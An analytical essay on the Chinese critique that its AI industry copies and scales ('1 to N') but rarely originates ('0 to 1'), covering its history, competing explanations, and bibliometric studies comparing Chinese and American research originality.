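# The Chinese "1 to N, not 0 to 1" critique of AI innovation

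## What the critique says and how ChatGPT set it off

Many Chinese researchers, executives and commentators have said that their country's artificial intelligence (AI) companies are strong at going from "1 to N" but weak at going from "0 to 1". Going from 0 to 1 means making something for which no working example exists, and going from 1 to N means copying, improving, scaling and applying what someone has already shown to work. Chinese speakers also say "1 to 10" or "1 to 100" instead of "1 to N", and in policy language 0 to 1 is called "original innovation".

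The critique became a national talking point after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People who repeat it usually claim that China has a gap in originality, that the gap has a particular cause, and that it matters. These claims are separate, so someone may accept that the gap exists but think it harmless, or worry about it but be mistaken about its cause.

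### Where the wording comes from

The typewriter example comes from the American investor Peter Thiel. In an excerpt from the book *Zero to One*, Thiel (2014) divided progress into copying things that work ("from 1 to n") and doing new things ("from 0 to 1"), and called China the "paradigmatic example" of copying. He wrote that China's 20-year plan was to become what the United States already was, and that the Chinese had copied railways, air conditioning and even entire cities.

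Thiel also held that an era can have both kinds of progress, either or neither, so the definition allows someone to be good at both copying and inventing. The inventor in the example starts with a typewriter and builds a word processor, which is new but draws on the earlier machine. Much of the argument about what counts as 0 to 1 in AI is about how much an invention may draw on earlier work.

The Chinese government took up the phrase before ChatGPT existed. On 21 January 2020, five state bodies issued a work plan for strengthening "0 to 1" basic research, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *加强“从0到1”基础研究工作方案* (2020). They wrote in its opening lines that they were issuing it because Chinese basic research lacks original "0 to 1" results. They did not mention Thiel, and they used the phrase to mean new fields, theories and methods in science, whereas he was writing about technology and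 business.

Their remedies suggest which causes they suspected. They wanted evaluators to stop ranking scientists by papers, titles, degrees and prizes. They also wanted a separate channel for original proposals, with no application deadline and looser requirements for preliminary results and proof of feasibility. They called for more money for scientists under 35 and a tax deduction to encourage companies to do basic research. The plan lists AI first among the "key core technologies" that raise hard scientific problems, but omits it from the list of frontier fields for original work, which starts with quantum science and brain science. The diagnosis was therefore official nearly three years before ChatGPT provided a famous example.

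### Why ChatGPT came as a surprise

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from text to predict the next piece of text. It passed a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users in two months, Shen (2023) wrote in the newspaper *Wenhui Bao*. It was a smaller engineering step than its reception suggests, a point Li Di, head of the Chinese chatbot company Xiaoice, made within weeks of its release in an interview that appears in English in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*. Li said that OpenAI had fine-tuned a model it already had, and that its innovation was to prove that new training methods on top of a large model could greatly improve conversation. Li thought other companies could gain the same experience.

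China had expected to be the country that surprised others. In 2017 its State Council, the national cabinet, set a goal of becoming a leading global centre of AI innovation by 2030. By 2021 Chinese institutions were producing about 40% of the world's AI journal papers and filing about 52% of its AI patent applications, according to Stanford figures cited in *Sora’s Surge* (Shan, 2024). The economist Roach (2023) described a long-standing Chinese assumption that plentiful data and weak privacy protection would give the country a structural advantage. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made a similar case in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, arguing that America led in discovery, China led in implementation, and implementation was about to matter more. He described the same division of strengths as the 1-to-N critique, but saw it as an advantage for China.

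Outsiders shared the expectation. An interviewee in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* complained that many Western observers had read the 2017 plan as proof that China already led, and that they overrated each new Chinese language model. One was Wu Dao 2.0, which had no paper or public interface and which people soon stopped discussing.

In February 2023, Zhao Hejuan, who runs the technology publication TMTPost, argued in *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field* (Zhao, 2023) that China had mistaken one branch of AI for all of it. Zhao recalled that the success of a wave of Chinese start-ups in facial and image recognition had led people to feel level with the rest of the world, or even ahead of it, and called this "just an illusion."

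### What people blamed

The most widely repeated line came from Liang Zheng, a technology-policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Liang Zheng told the newspaper *Economic Observer* in March 2023 that no Chinese company was investing heavily in fundamental research: "No one is doing the step from 0 to ..." Jiang's *China’s ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision* published the English version a month later. Liang Zheng blamed a market that gives long-term thinkers too little support. *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a similar view from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan said that profit constrains Chinese technology companies more tightly and that the United States has a much longer tradition of open-ended AI research; OpenAI itself began as a non-profit.

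The complaint about short-term profit overlaps with another, about the habit of following others. A December 2022 blog post, 01.me's *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?*, best describes how the two work together inside a company. The blogger wrote that anyone who proposes a new design has to say which customer can use it, how much money it will make, and why nobody else has thought of it. The last question makes an idea's novelty count against it. The blogger doubted that a project like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from London's DeepMind, would even be approved. The blogger added that colleagues treat a paper from Google or Microsoft as scripture but ignore the same theory when an expert in their own company proposes it.

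Critics who complained about weak basic research often blamed a shortage of talent. Peking University's *关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议*, a memo on the state of Chinese AI, described the main problem as a scarcity of top people who had mastered both algorithms and engineering. It said China was strong in computer vision but comparatively weak in natural language processing and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outputs. OpenAI had combined those two weaker fields in ChatGPT.

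China had people able to enter them. According to figures Shan used, 47% of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2022 had first degrees from Chinese universities, but only 28% worked in China, compared with 42% in the United States. AMiner's *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023) counted 87 people on OpenAI's team, with an average age of 32, including three Tsinghua graduates. The team's makeup counts against the view that such work needs decades of national accumulation.

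Commentators abroad pointed to state control, an explanation that people inside China mostly avoided, at least in public. Matsakis explained that Chinese companies must censor politically sensitive content, and a chatbot's output is hard to predict, so releasing one to the public is dangerous for them in a way that it is not for an American company. Shan, writing from Singapore, added that censorship reduces the amount of Chinese writing on history, culture and society, and therefore the supply of good training data. One Chinese team said that it had about a tenth as much Chinese text as English.

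These are real handicaps, but they explain a cautious launch better than they explain the lack of a model to launch. Tsinghua researchers did publish a large language model in 2022, GLM-130B, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, but GPT-3 was two years old by then. Censorship of public chatbots can hardly explain that delay in a research model, though thin data might explain part of it.

US chip controls can't explain why nobody in China built ChatGPT first, because the United States announced its sweeping controls on advanced chips in October 2022, only weeks before ChatGPT came out. The controls affect how fast China could catch up afterwards. The amount of hardware needed was also within reach. Shan put the training of ChatGPT at 10,000 or more of Nvidia's A100 chips, and by 2023 a single Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, had a stock of 10,000.

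All five explanations rest on the assumption that the question is about China. Bao Yungang, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was less sure. In remarks that Jiang reported, Bao said one could ask the same question of Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bao did list what it takes to build a ChatGPT, including visionary leaders, first-rate teams and a lot of money, and gave much credit to OpenAI's 2019 decision to let investors earn a capped profit.

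In *环球时报专访AI业内人士*, a set of interviews by Zhang and Yang published in the Chinese-language *Global Times* in May 2023, Ding Lei, a former head of data science at PayPal, called OpenAI a rare species and said America might not have a second one. He said Google had not got there first because large companies split projects into small tasks for separate departments, and training such a model is hard to split. This is a serious objection to any explanation based on national character, since ChatGPT came from one company and most American institutions failed to produce it too. His point does less to rebut the complaint about a whole system, because a country with more open-ended research laboratories has more chances that one of them will succeed by luck.

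The debate resumed in February 2024, when OpenAI showed Sora, a model that turns text into video, and users of the social network Weibo argued over whether the gap had widened. That year Liu Dongmei, who holds a senior post at a state institute for science policy, told China Daily that Chinese companies lagged slightly in foundation models because they lacked computing power, top talent and investment. Liu's remedies included finding profitable uses as soon as possible and putting the proceeds into model research. Liang Zheng had blamed the shortage of patient work on a market that does not support it. They can't both have the emphasis right, and the difference matters in practice, since Liang's view would mean protecting researchers from the market, while Liu would use market profits to fund them.

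### Liang Wenfeng's diagnosis

The most developed version of the critique came from Liang Wenfeng, who was trying to refute it in practice. Liang founded DeepSeek, an AI company that High-Flyer finances. In July 2024 he gave the Chinese business publication *Waves* a long interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates with notes. DeepSeek had just attracted attention in Silicon Valley with V2, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. DeepSeek's researchers had changed the model's architecture, the design of the neural network as distinct from the data and computing power used to train it. The interviewer observed that most Chinese companies simply copied the architecture of Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta.

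Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese work needed about four times as much computing power to get the same result. Weaker model design and training methods doubled the requirement, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. People often described such differences as a lag of one or two years, but Liang said "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", and that unless this changed, China would always be a follower.

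Liang Wenfeng said Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise a dense group of talented people to produce something new. He did not blame a shortage of money, since China's economy was large and the profits of ByteDance and Tencent were not low by world standards. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, everyone from investors to the big technology companies decided that the gap was too wide and turned to applications. He traced this reaction to thirty years in which Chinese companies made money from other people's technology. They had treated Moore's Law, the regular improvement of computer chips, as something that "falls out of the sky" every 18 months, although generations of engineers had worked to bring it about.

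According to the interview, DeepSeek's staff could use its computing cluster without asking permission, and nobody assigned them fixed roles. One of V2's main innovations began as a young researcher's own idea, which a team then spent months getting to work. Nobody on the V2 team had returned to China from abroad.

Liang Wenfeng said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is slightly at odds with the diagnosis that companies lack confidence. The two probably explain different problems, since a chip shortage limits how large an experiment a company can run, while a lack of confidence stops it from trying an unfamiliar one.

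Liang Wenfeng also thought the condition was temporary. He attributed it to a phase of economic development and expected it to pass once people saw original work bring others fame and fortune. Xinmin Weekly (2025) used the diagnosis as a subheading in February 2025, after DeepSeek's later model R1 had made the company famous.

### How much the speakers' word is worth

Nearly everyone in this debate had something to gain from a particular answer. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua professor who told interviewers in December 2022 that China must have its own large models, had founded an AI start-up. Kai-Fu Lee said in May 2024 that China's users "didn't have a ChatGPT moment" because no Chinese chatbot had been good enough, and Fortune (2024) reported the remark alongside the launch of an AI assistant by Lee's own company. Scholars at state institutions who call for more basic research are employed in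 the sector that would receive the money. Liang Wenfeng was also making a pitch to recruits when he told *Waves* that the hardest problems attract the best people and that China's top talent went unrecognised because it lacked such problems to work on.

The critique has less independent support than its repetition suggests. In May 2024, Shan quoted "an industry observer" to show that China lacked an environment for breakthroughs, but the words were Liang Zheng's from fourteen months earlier. Liang Zheng's "no one" also covered only companies, so it left out the Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B and the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A Microsoft executive ranked the academy among the world's three leaders in early 2023.

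Admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Liang Wenfeng called V2, his company's best-known product, "quite ordinary" by the standard of what happens daily in the United States. Testimony is also good evidence of what people believed, and here belief may be one of the causes. *Waves* reported a prevailing view that Americans excel at going from 0 to 1 and Chinese at going from 1 to 10, and gave it as part of the reason Chinese companies had rarely touched model architecture. One researcher told *Waves* that such an idea would be rejected at the decision stage because most people lacked the confidence to back it. If that is right, the critique has helped to bring about what it describes. But interviews cannot establish whether Chinese laboratories do less original work than comparable American ones, or what they would have done under other rules.

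Almost nobody in the debate denied that a gap existed in 2023, but people disagreed more sharply about whether it mattered. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued that it did not matter much. In the interview with Zhang and Yang, Zhou said the breakthrough had come first in America because Americans had settled which direction to take. Now that everyone knew the direction, he saw no insurmountable technical obstacle, and he thought Chinese companies were better at engineering and at finding uses. Zhou scored many Chinese models at 60 or 70 against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and put the lag at about two years. By November the estimate had fallen to between one year and 18 months, according to Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023). Zhou had a commercial interest in this argument because 360 was selling AI applications,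 but the argument does not depend on that interest. Huang (2025), in *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, later defended "1 to 10" as a path worth choosing.

Zhou and Liang Wenfeng saw much the same lag, but Zhou thought hard work would close it. Liang Wenfeng thought a follower could keep narrowing the gap forever and still only reach the frontier, meaning the most capable systems in existence, after someone else. Zhou seems to have shared this concern. When asked what question to put to ChatGPT's creators, Zhou wanted to know why they had kept going after the market responded poorly to their first two models.

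## The historical claims behind the critique

People who expect China to keep following rather than leading often appeal to history. Some go back several centuries, while others start with the market reforms of 1978 and the copying that followed. The recent history is much better documented, but most of the claims about national character come from the older history.

### The Needham Question

Joseph Needham, a British historian of Chinese science, asked why China had once been so far ahead of other civilisations and why it no longer was. The economist Justin Yifu Lin described the extent of this lead in *The Needham Puzzle* (Lin, 1995). By the late eleventh century, China was producing an estimated 150,000 tons of iron a year, which was five to six times as much per person as Europe. In the thirteenth century it had a water-powered machine for spinning hemp that was as advanced as anything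 in Europe until about 1700. China also invented gunpowder, the magnetic compass, paper and printing. These inventions are 0 to 1 by any reading of the slogan, so the Chinese can't always have lacked the ability to invent.

Caixin's *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Occur in China* (2022) points out that the Needham Question is two questions, one about science and one about technology. In passages that Huang Ping quotes, Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua, answers the one about science. He says ancient China had neither mathematical and experimental science nor the West's older "rational science". He thinks Chinese culture lacks a spirit of pursuing knowledge for its own sake, while its tradition of learning for practical use is overwhelmingly strong.

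Gunpowder doesn't contradict Wu's answer, because he grants that China had technique. But that concession makes his answer an awkward explanation for the absence of a Chinese ChatGPT, since a practical culture ought to be good at building a useful product on an existing model. His answer works better for the years of research before ChatGPT, when large language models had no obvious use.

Lin blamed incentives. He modelled invention as a series of random draws, in which a farmer or artisan tries something and occasionally beats the best existing method. If each try has a chance *p* of success, then *n* independent tries produce at least one improvement with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. China had an early advantage because its large population made more tries. Lin thought Chinese invention slowed after the fourteenth century because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, which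 lowers *p*. Europe avoided this slowdown because science raised the quality of the draws, and because one experimenter could make as many tries in a year as thousands of farmers in their lifetimes.

Lin argued that the civil service examinations kept China from making this change by giving talented people more reason to study other subjects. Candidates had to memorise Confucian classics totalling 431,286 characters, which took six years at 200 characters a day, and then read commentaries several times as long. Few had any reason to learn mathematics or experimental method as well. Lin believed people could still think originally under this system, and cited Wang Yangming, an unorthodox philosopher whose followers set up hundreds of private academies even though the Ming court banned his teaching three times.

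Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also blames the examinations. In *The Rise and Fall of the East* (2023), he argues that they made ideas uniform, an effect that Lin played down, and that the Communist Party's system for managing officials still does so. According to *A Civilization of Exams*, a review in Lawfare, he thinks innovation stagnated whenever China overemphasized examinations, stability and autocracy.

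The difference matters when applying this history to AI. If Lin is right, China needed to change what it rewarded, and it abolished the examinations in 1905. If Yasheng Huang is right, the problem may last as long as the political system does. Shi's *The Long Shadow of the Imperial Examination System*, a statistical study, found that the examinations' legacy helps innovation and business creation in China today, partly by raising education levels. This fits Lin's account better, because a tradition of hard study that held science back when the syllabus was Confucius would help it once the syllabus included physics.

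Some historians think the question itself is a mistake. Sivin (1982), in *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China*, quoted Needham's version to dispute it. Sivin held that historical research can't explain why something failed to happen, and that China did have a scientific revolution by historians' usual criteria, though without the social consequences people expect of one. Elman's *China and the World History of Science* calls the focus on Chinese "failure" "historiographically misguided". Their objections are serious ones for anyone who uses Needham to explain ChatGPT. Europe had only one scientific revolution, and China lacked many things at the time, so it is very hard to tell which of them mattered.

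*The AI industrial revolution* (Chow, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Erik Baark, an emeritus professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, asked the reverse question: why China can now contribute to global science and innovation, and why its innovation even seems to have a dynamism of its own. Any explanation of the earlier stagnation has to allow for this change. Lin's explanation can account for it because incentives can change within a generation. The change is harder to reconcile with Wu's explanation, unless science no longer needs many people who love knowledge for its own sake.

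Guo and Xu (2026) are less confident than Baark. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, they argue that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will prevent China from leading such a revolution. This is a weaker reply to Baark than it first appears, because a country can invent things and still manage its economy badly.

### Copying in the reform era

Recent examples of Chinese companies imitating foreign ones are easy to find. Wang Xing copied Facebook, Twitter and Groupon before building Meituan, a profitable delivery and services company. In an interview with Elstrom (2018), *The race for AI supremacy*, Kai-Fu Lee called being a copycat "the best training ever". He said most copycats fail, but those who learn from their first copy can build something formidable with their next company.

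In 2012, Dan Breznitz, a political economist who studies innovation, told a US congressional commission that Chinese competitors to a new American internet service could appear within weeks (*Testimony of Dan Breznitz*). He said Western venture capital firms in China encouraged this by guaranteeing investment to founders who imitated recent Silicon Valley start-ups. That funding makes it hard to blame Chinese culture for the copying.

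In *The Run of the Red Queen* (2011), Breznitz and Michael Murphree had already argued that a country can sustain growth without cutting-edge innovation. Companies now divide production between countries, so one country can specialise in inventing a product and another in improving and making it. Breznitz called China's speciality "second-generation innovation", which includes combining established technologies in new ways, redesigning products to make them easier to manufacture, and organising production better. The title compares Chinese companies to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who runs as fast as she can to stay in the same place, because they kept up with the technological frontier without advancing it.

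Breznitz acknowledged the gap, saying that scholars had struggled to name a single significant new product that was wholly Chinese. He also conceded that inventing brings the highest profits, though to fewer people, while China's specialities bring lower margins and more jobs. According to Berfrois' *All the Running China Can Do*, he attributed the gap to national and regional policy, which had accidentally created two innovation systems that so far ruled out novel products.

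Others thought the same institutions would hold China back. In "Why China Can't Innovate" (Harvard Business Review, 2014), Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan blamed state control of universities, which left "too many decisions to too few, too self-important, people". *The Ties that Bind*, a Brookings commentary on the article, extended the criticism to engineers' professional societies, where its author had watched party members end a rambling discussion by saying that the Party would not be interested. The Diplomat published an article with the same title as the Harvard Business Review piece that year, and it also blamed the system.

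Ten years later, in *The World's Innovation Fire-Breathing Dragon*, Atkinson (2024) judged that China was on course to become a real innovator. The Party had not loosened its hold on universities. These are opinions rather than measurements, but if Atkinson is even roughly right, party control was not the absolute barrier the 2014 title implied.

Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) applied the argument to AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee said that researchers everywhere already knew the important algorithms, so speed, execution, capital and data were what mattered now. A review in Fortune (2018) summarised Lee as saying that AI engineers now need only be competent, not geniuses. Lee's main example of the data advantage was WeChat, Tencent's app, where the average Chinese internet user spent half of their time online. Tencent knew more about each of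 its users than Google did, even though Google might have more users overall.

ChatGPT counted against this forecast in two ways. The age of discovery had not ended, and the data that mattered most was text, which language models need and which was scarce in Chinese. Lee had in mind records of payments and food deliveries, which help a company recommend products. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China a story, which he called apocryphal, of a senior official calling Lee to ask why the Americans had come up with ChatGPT.

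Lee argued, though, only that the best implementer gains if discoveries become rare or spread quickly. In March 2025 Lee put China about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in others, such as infrastructure software engineering, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025). Lee had previously estimated that China was six to nine months behind in everything.

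### Railways, phones and electric cars

Huang Ping lists high-speed rail, 5G and electric vehicles as proof that China is good at "application innovation". People who think China has outgrown copying cite much the same industries. These industries fit both views because they began with foreign technology and then advanced far beyond it.

China based its early high-speed trains on Japanese and European designs, then built the world's largest high-speed rail network. In telecoms, Huawei and its rival ZTE started with cheap, rugged versions of foreign equipment, and Breznitz noted that neither was a favourite of the central government in its early years. Most of the essential patents in China's own 3G standard covered foreign technologies. Its 4G standard was the first to win support from foreign companies, and by the 5G era Huawei was one of the world's largest patent holders.

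Companies don't always learn to develop technology by imitating it, and cars are the clearest example. The government made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with state-owned firms, and Breznitz found that these tended to make the Chinese partners more dependent on foreign technology. Some even lost whatever ability they may have had to develop cars themselves. China did better with electric vehicles, where companies such as BYD developed their own batteries and cars.

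Whether such progress counts as 0 to 1 is still an open question. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that WeChat never had a moment when it shocked the world as the iPhone did. Tencent kept adding features and dropping those that failed. In Lee's view, this produced the most innovative social network anywhere, which Facebook then copied. If enough small steps can produce something others want to copy, the line between 1 to N and 0 to 1 is less sharp than the slogan suggests. The economist Lu Feng goes further and sees innovation as growing naturally out of a complete industrial system, more than out of individual vision, according to Sinification's *China's Strategy of Industrial Abundance*.

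### Huang Ping's case for "1 to 10"

Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, accepts the critique's description of China but rejects its usual remedy. His September 2025 essay divides the AI competition with the United States into three stages:

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2019 | Laid the foundations of deep learning and made the chips | Followed closely and applied AI to finance and online shopping |
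| 2020 to 2023 | Led in software and hardware, with GPT-3 and then ChatGPT | Built general models, but put more weight on industrial uses |
| 2024 onwards | Still leads in general models and chip architecture | Competes within the same technological generation, starting with DeepSeek-V2 |

Huang Ping calls the present stage a stalemate. Neither country can soon dominate the other, so resilience may matter more than breakthroughs, and the country whose technology is "most usable, cheap and reliable" will win. He thinks this suits China because of its huge market and unusually complete supply chains. In the region around Shenzhen, a manufacturer can find everything from raw materials to logistics within 100 kilometres. He says China should aim for "not losing", which would in practice be a win.

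The third stage fits his thesis poorly because it begins with DeepSeek-V2's new architecture, which a specialist in "1 to 10" would not be expected to produce. His evidence on chips is also weaker than it looks. He says Huawei's Ascend 910B reached about 90% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 at running models, but the A100 dates from 2020 and Nvidia had since replaced it.

His most contentious advice is not to overinvest in basic research. He says that applied projects have taken large sums under the label of basic research and produced papers that industry can't use. He also says that foreign governments block technologies but not basic science, which nobody can block. So he thinks the state should act mainly as a customer, buying AI for hospitals, schools, transport and state-owned industries, and let companies choose the technology. He also wants local governments to have more room to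 experiment, and China to stay open to foreign partners even if they do not reciprocate.

If people are mislabelling applied projects as basic research, funders should check the labels rather than spend less on basic research. The point about open science is better, but a country benefits from open knowledge only if it can use it. Lin cited many studies finding that the success of imported technology depends on a country's ability to adapt it, which in turn depends on its own research. A country therefore needs scientists even to follow others well. The plan also assumes that China is good at spreading technology through its economy, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes using measurements of adoption.

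Huang Ping draws on his colleague Zheng Yongnian, who reached a different conclusion from a similar diagnosis. Zheng (2023), in *Strategies for China to Overcome the “Middle Technology Trap”*, placed Chinese technology at "4–7" on a scale of ten, short of both "0 to 1" creation and the top levels of 8 to 10. The trap is the danger that a country rises by taking in foreign industry and then stalls before reaching the frontier. The Star's *Can China pull itself out of the 'middle technology trap'* (2024) reported his opponents' reply that China had already passed the United States in some respects. One rating for a whole economy can't capture such variation, so "4–7" is better read as a broad judgement than as a measurement.

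*Empirical analysis for China's middle-technology status* (Lai and Meng, 2023), a companion to Zheng's article, argued that China can escape the trap only by vigorously promoting original technology. Liang Wenfeng drew the same conclusion for AI. Huang Ping reports that, during two years of fieldwork, research institutes and companies were far less optimistic about Chinese technology than the public was. This supports the diagnosis he shares with Zheng but does not show which remedy would work.

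### Earlier copyists

The main weakness of claims about a fixed culture is timing, because a trait that has lasted two thousand years can't by itself explain why Chinese companies changed so much in forty. Incentives can explain that change. In Project Syndicate's *China's Long March Back to Stagnation*, the economic historian Debin Ma credits the growth of those decades to markets rather than state institutions. A defender of the cultural view could reply that China has changed only in how it applies ideas, not in how it originates them. That position is reasonable, but it needs evidence about recent research, which the Needham Question can't provide.

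Other countries had a reputation for copying before they became technological leaders. Samuel Slater memorized the design of England's cotton-spinning machines and left for the United States in 1789, despite England's ban on skilled textile workers emigrating. He had copies running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, and people in his home town called him "Slater the Traitor". Westerners also long dismissed Japan as a nation of imitators. Japan opened its first railway in 1872 with British engineers and locomotives, and in 1964 it opened the world's first high-speed line, whose successors China later copied.

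These cases refute the claim that a country of copyists must remain one. They do not show that such a country is likely to become an innovator, because people choose them knowing how they ended. Lai, Huang and Yuan (2023), in *East Asian Economies' Experience of Successfully Crossing the Middle Technology Trap*, studied Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and described the economies that crossed the trap as "a select few". A fair estimate of China's chances would also count the countries that imported technology and stalled. The comparison also does not establish how long catching up takes; Japan's two railways were 92 years apart.

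## What measurements of research and adoption show

The slogan implies two measurable differences. Chinese papers should start new directions less often than American papers do (0 to 1), and Chinese companies should adopt new technology faster than companies elsewhere (1 to N). Counts give the first claim some support, and more for AI than for science as a whole. The second claim is harder to support than most people who repeat the slogan assume.

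### How researchers measure originality

The best-known measure is the disruption index, which tests whether later authors who cite a paper still bother to cite the work it drew on. Let *f* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *r* the number that cite only its references. Then:

disruption = (*f* − *b*) / (*f* + *b* + *r*)

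If 10 later papers cite only the paper, 5 cite both the paper and its references, and 5 cite only the references, the score is (10 − 5)/20 = 0.25. The scale runs from −1, when every later paper cites both, to 1, when every later paper cites only the paper. Patents can also have scores. In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) compare a 1987 patent on a method of copying DNA, which scores 1, with Amazon's patent on one-click ordering, which scores much lower. One weakness of the score is that an obscure paper with a single citation can also score 1.

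A paper's novelty is how unusual its combination of ideas is when it is published. Researchers judge this from the paper's keywords or the journals it cites, so a paper that cites both a dentistry journal and an astronomy journal is novel if hardly any others cite the two together. Lockhart and colleagues trained a model on past papers to estimate the probability *p* of each combination, and defined novelty as −log *p*. They measured prescience, or how much more common an unusual combination later became, as the fall in novelty over the next two years. With logarithms to base 10, a one-in-a-million combination has a novelty of 6. If its probability rises to one in a hundred within two years, its novelty falls to 2 and its prescience is 4.

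Prescience comes closest to what the critics mean by "0 to 1", because a paper is prescient only if other people's later work takes the same direction.

### Joining trends and starting them

Lockhart and colleagues applied these measures to tens of millions of English-language articles from 1990 to 2023 in the Web of Science, a database of papers and citations. They also looked for emerging areas, meaning groups of keywords that were growing fast and increasingly appearing together. China became the leader in these areas about a decade ago, before it led in the number of papers. Chinese scientists appear in nearly three times as many emerging areas as American scientists. Lockhart and colleagues call this skill "neither trivial nor merely imitative", which seems right, since joining a field early requires judging which field others will choose.

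China has the largest share of papers with prescient combinations of keywords, but it lags behind the United States and Europe in prescient combinations of journals, which show researchers drawing on rarely combined disciplines. This gap remains after adjusting for the number of papers each publishes.

The journal result is also more robust than the keyword result. Retraining the model without Chinese papers lowered China's keyword score, and leaving out American or European papers did the same to theirs, but the journal scores barely changed. This suggests that some of each country's keyword prescience comes from compatriots adopting the same vocabulary. Chinese papers with prescient journal combinations also cluster between the 90th and 95th percentiles, while American and European ones are more common in the top 1%, a difference that matters because the slogan is about breakthroughs.

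The authors' findings for AI were largely what the critics would expect. The United States kept its advantage in prescience, most clearly in AI and biomedicine, while China led in emerging areas across most of the strategic fields they examined. Individual fields contain fewer papers, so these results are less certain than the overall ones. The two-year window also misses ideas that take a decade to catch on. The authors suggest that an unusual paper may start a trend more easily if it comes from a prestigious country, in which case part of the Western lead reflects prestige. India's recent improvement is some evidence against that.

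### Are Chinese citations inflated?

A common objection to China's citation figures is that Chinese researchers cite one another too much. A Japanese government institute found that 62% of the citations to China's most-cited papers came from within China, against 24% for the United States. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) tested the objection in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, using about 45 million publications from 1980 to 2025. A country that publishes many papers will receive many domestic citations even if everyone cites at random, so they compared the real citation network with ten randomly shuffled versions that kept publication dates and each paper's number of references and citations the same.

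Chinese researchers cited their compatriots more than chance would predict, but so did researchers in every large country, and China's excess had been shrinking for about fifteen years. The raw percentage is therefore a poor reason to dismiss Chinese science.

Deng and colleagues then compared countries on what they call persistent disruption, in which a paper displaces the work it cites and is not displaced by later work that cites it. To measure the first part, they calculated a disruption score for each link between a paper and one of its references, and averaged the scores. For the second, they did the same with the links between the paper and the later work that cites it. Chinese papers have converged with Western ones on displacing earlier work but still trail on avoiding displacement, though that gap is narrowing.

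The authors conclude that Chinese papers are increasingly capable of "genuinely paradigm-shifting work". This goes further than their evidence, which is national averages across all of science. A Chinese national strategy project funded this team, and American defence agencies helped to fund Lockhart's.

### China ahead on novelty

*The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) contradicts the "1 to N" slogan. It covers 26 million journal papers from 1990 to 2019 and counts a paper as novel if at least a tenth of the journal pairs in its references occurred less often than chance would predict. China produced 8.69% of all papers and 9.01% of the novel ones, so its share of novel papers was 1.04 times its share of all papers. The same ratio for the United States was 1.01.

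Ke and colleagues describe differences of this size as small. China's lead was larger for "atypical" papers, which add a few unusual pairs to a conventional set of references and are more likely to become highly cited. The ratios for these papers were 1.31 for China and 1.07 for the United States. But China's advantage came from a few disciplines, especially materials science and chemistry, whereas American researchers produced more atypical papers than the world average in every discipline. The study also left out conference papers, and AI researchers publish much of their leading work at conferences, so these figures are weak evidence about AI research.

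### China's share of AI papers

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) covers only AI. Hung used OpenAlex, an open database that includes conference papers, and split the credit for each paper among its authors' countries. China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 4.90% in 2000 to 35.91% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.56% to 12.01%. China's share dropped from 28.66% in 2010 to 17.02% in 2015 before rising again.

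The critics never doubted the quantity of Chinese research, so Hung's citation figures are more relevant than the publication counts. Among the countries studied, China had about 38% of the publications in 2025 but about 48% of the high-impact ones, those in the top quarter for citations per year. The United States had a slightly smaller share of high-impact papers than of papers overall. This differs from the older picture in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025), which counted 1,408 papers in leading AI journals in 2017 and found that China had 49% of them, but described Chinese work as incremental and less cited than Western work.

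Hung treats citations as a sign of influence, not of quality. The figures are also not adjusted for domestic citations, which a country with over a third of the world's papers will receive in large numbers even if its researchers cite fairly.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Papers covered | What counts as a success | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockhart and colleagues | All fields, 1990–2023 | Top 5% for prescience | Larger share on keywords, behind on journals |
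| Deng and colleagues | All fields, 1980–2025 | Average disruption per link | Behind on one half of the measure, but catching up |
| Ke and colleagues | Journal papers, 1990–2019 | Novel references, about 38% of papers | Slightly ahead |
| Hung | AI papers, 2000–2025 | Top quarter for citations | Far ahead |

Much of the difference between these results comes from their thresholds. A test that 38% of papers pass is a poor measure of rare originality, and China does worst where the threshold is highest.

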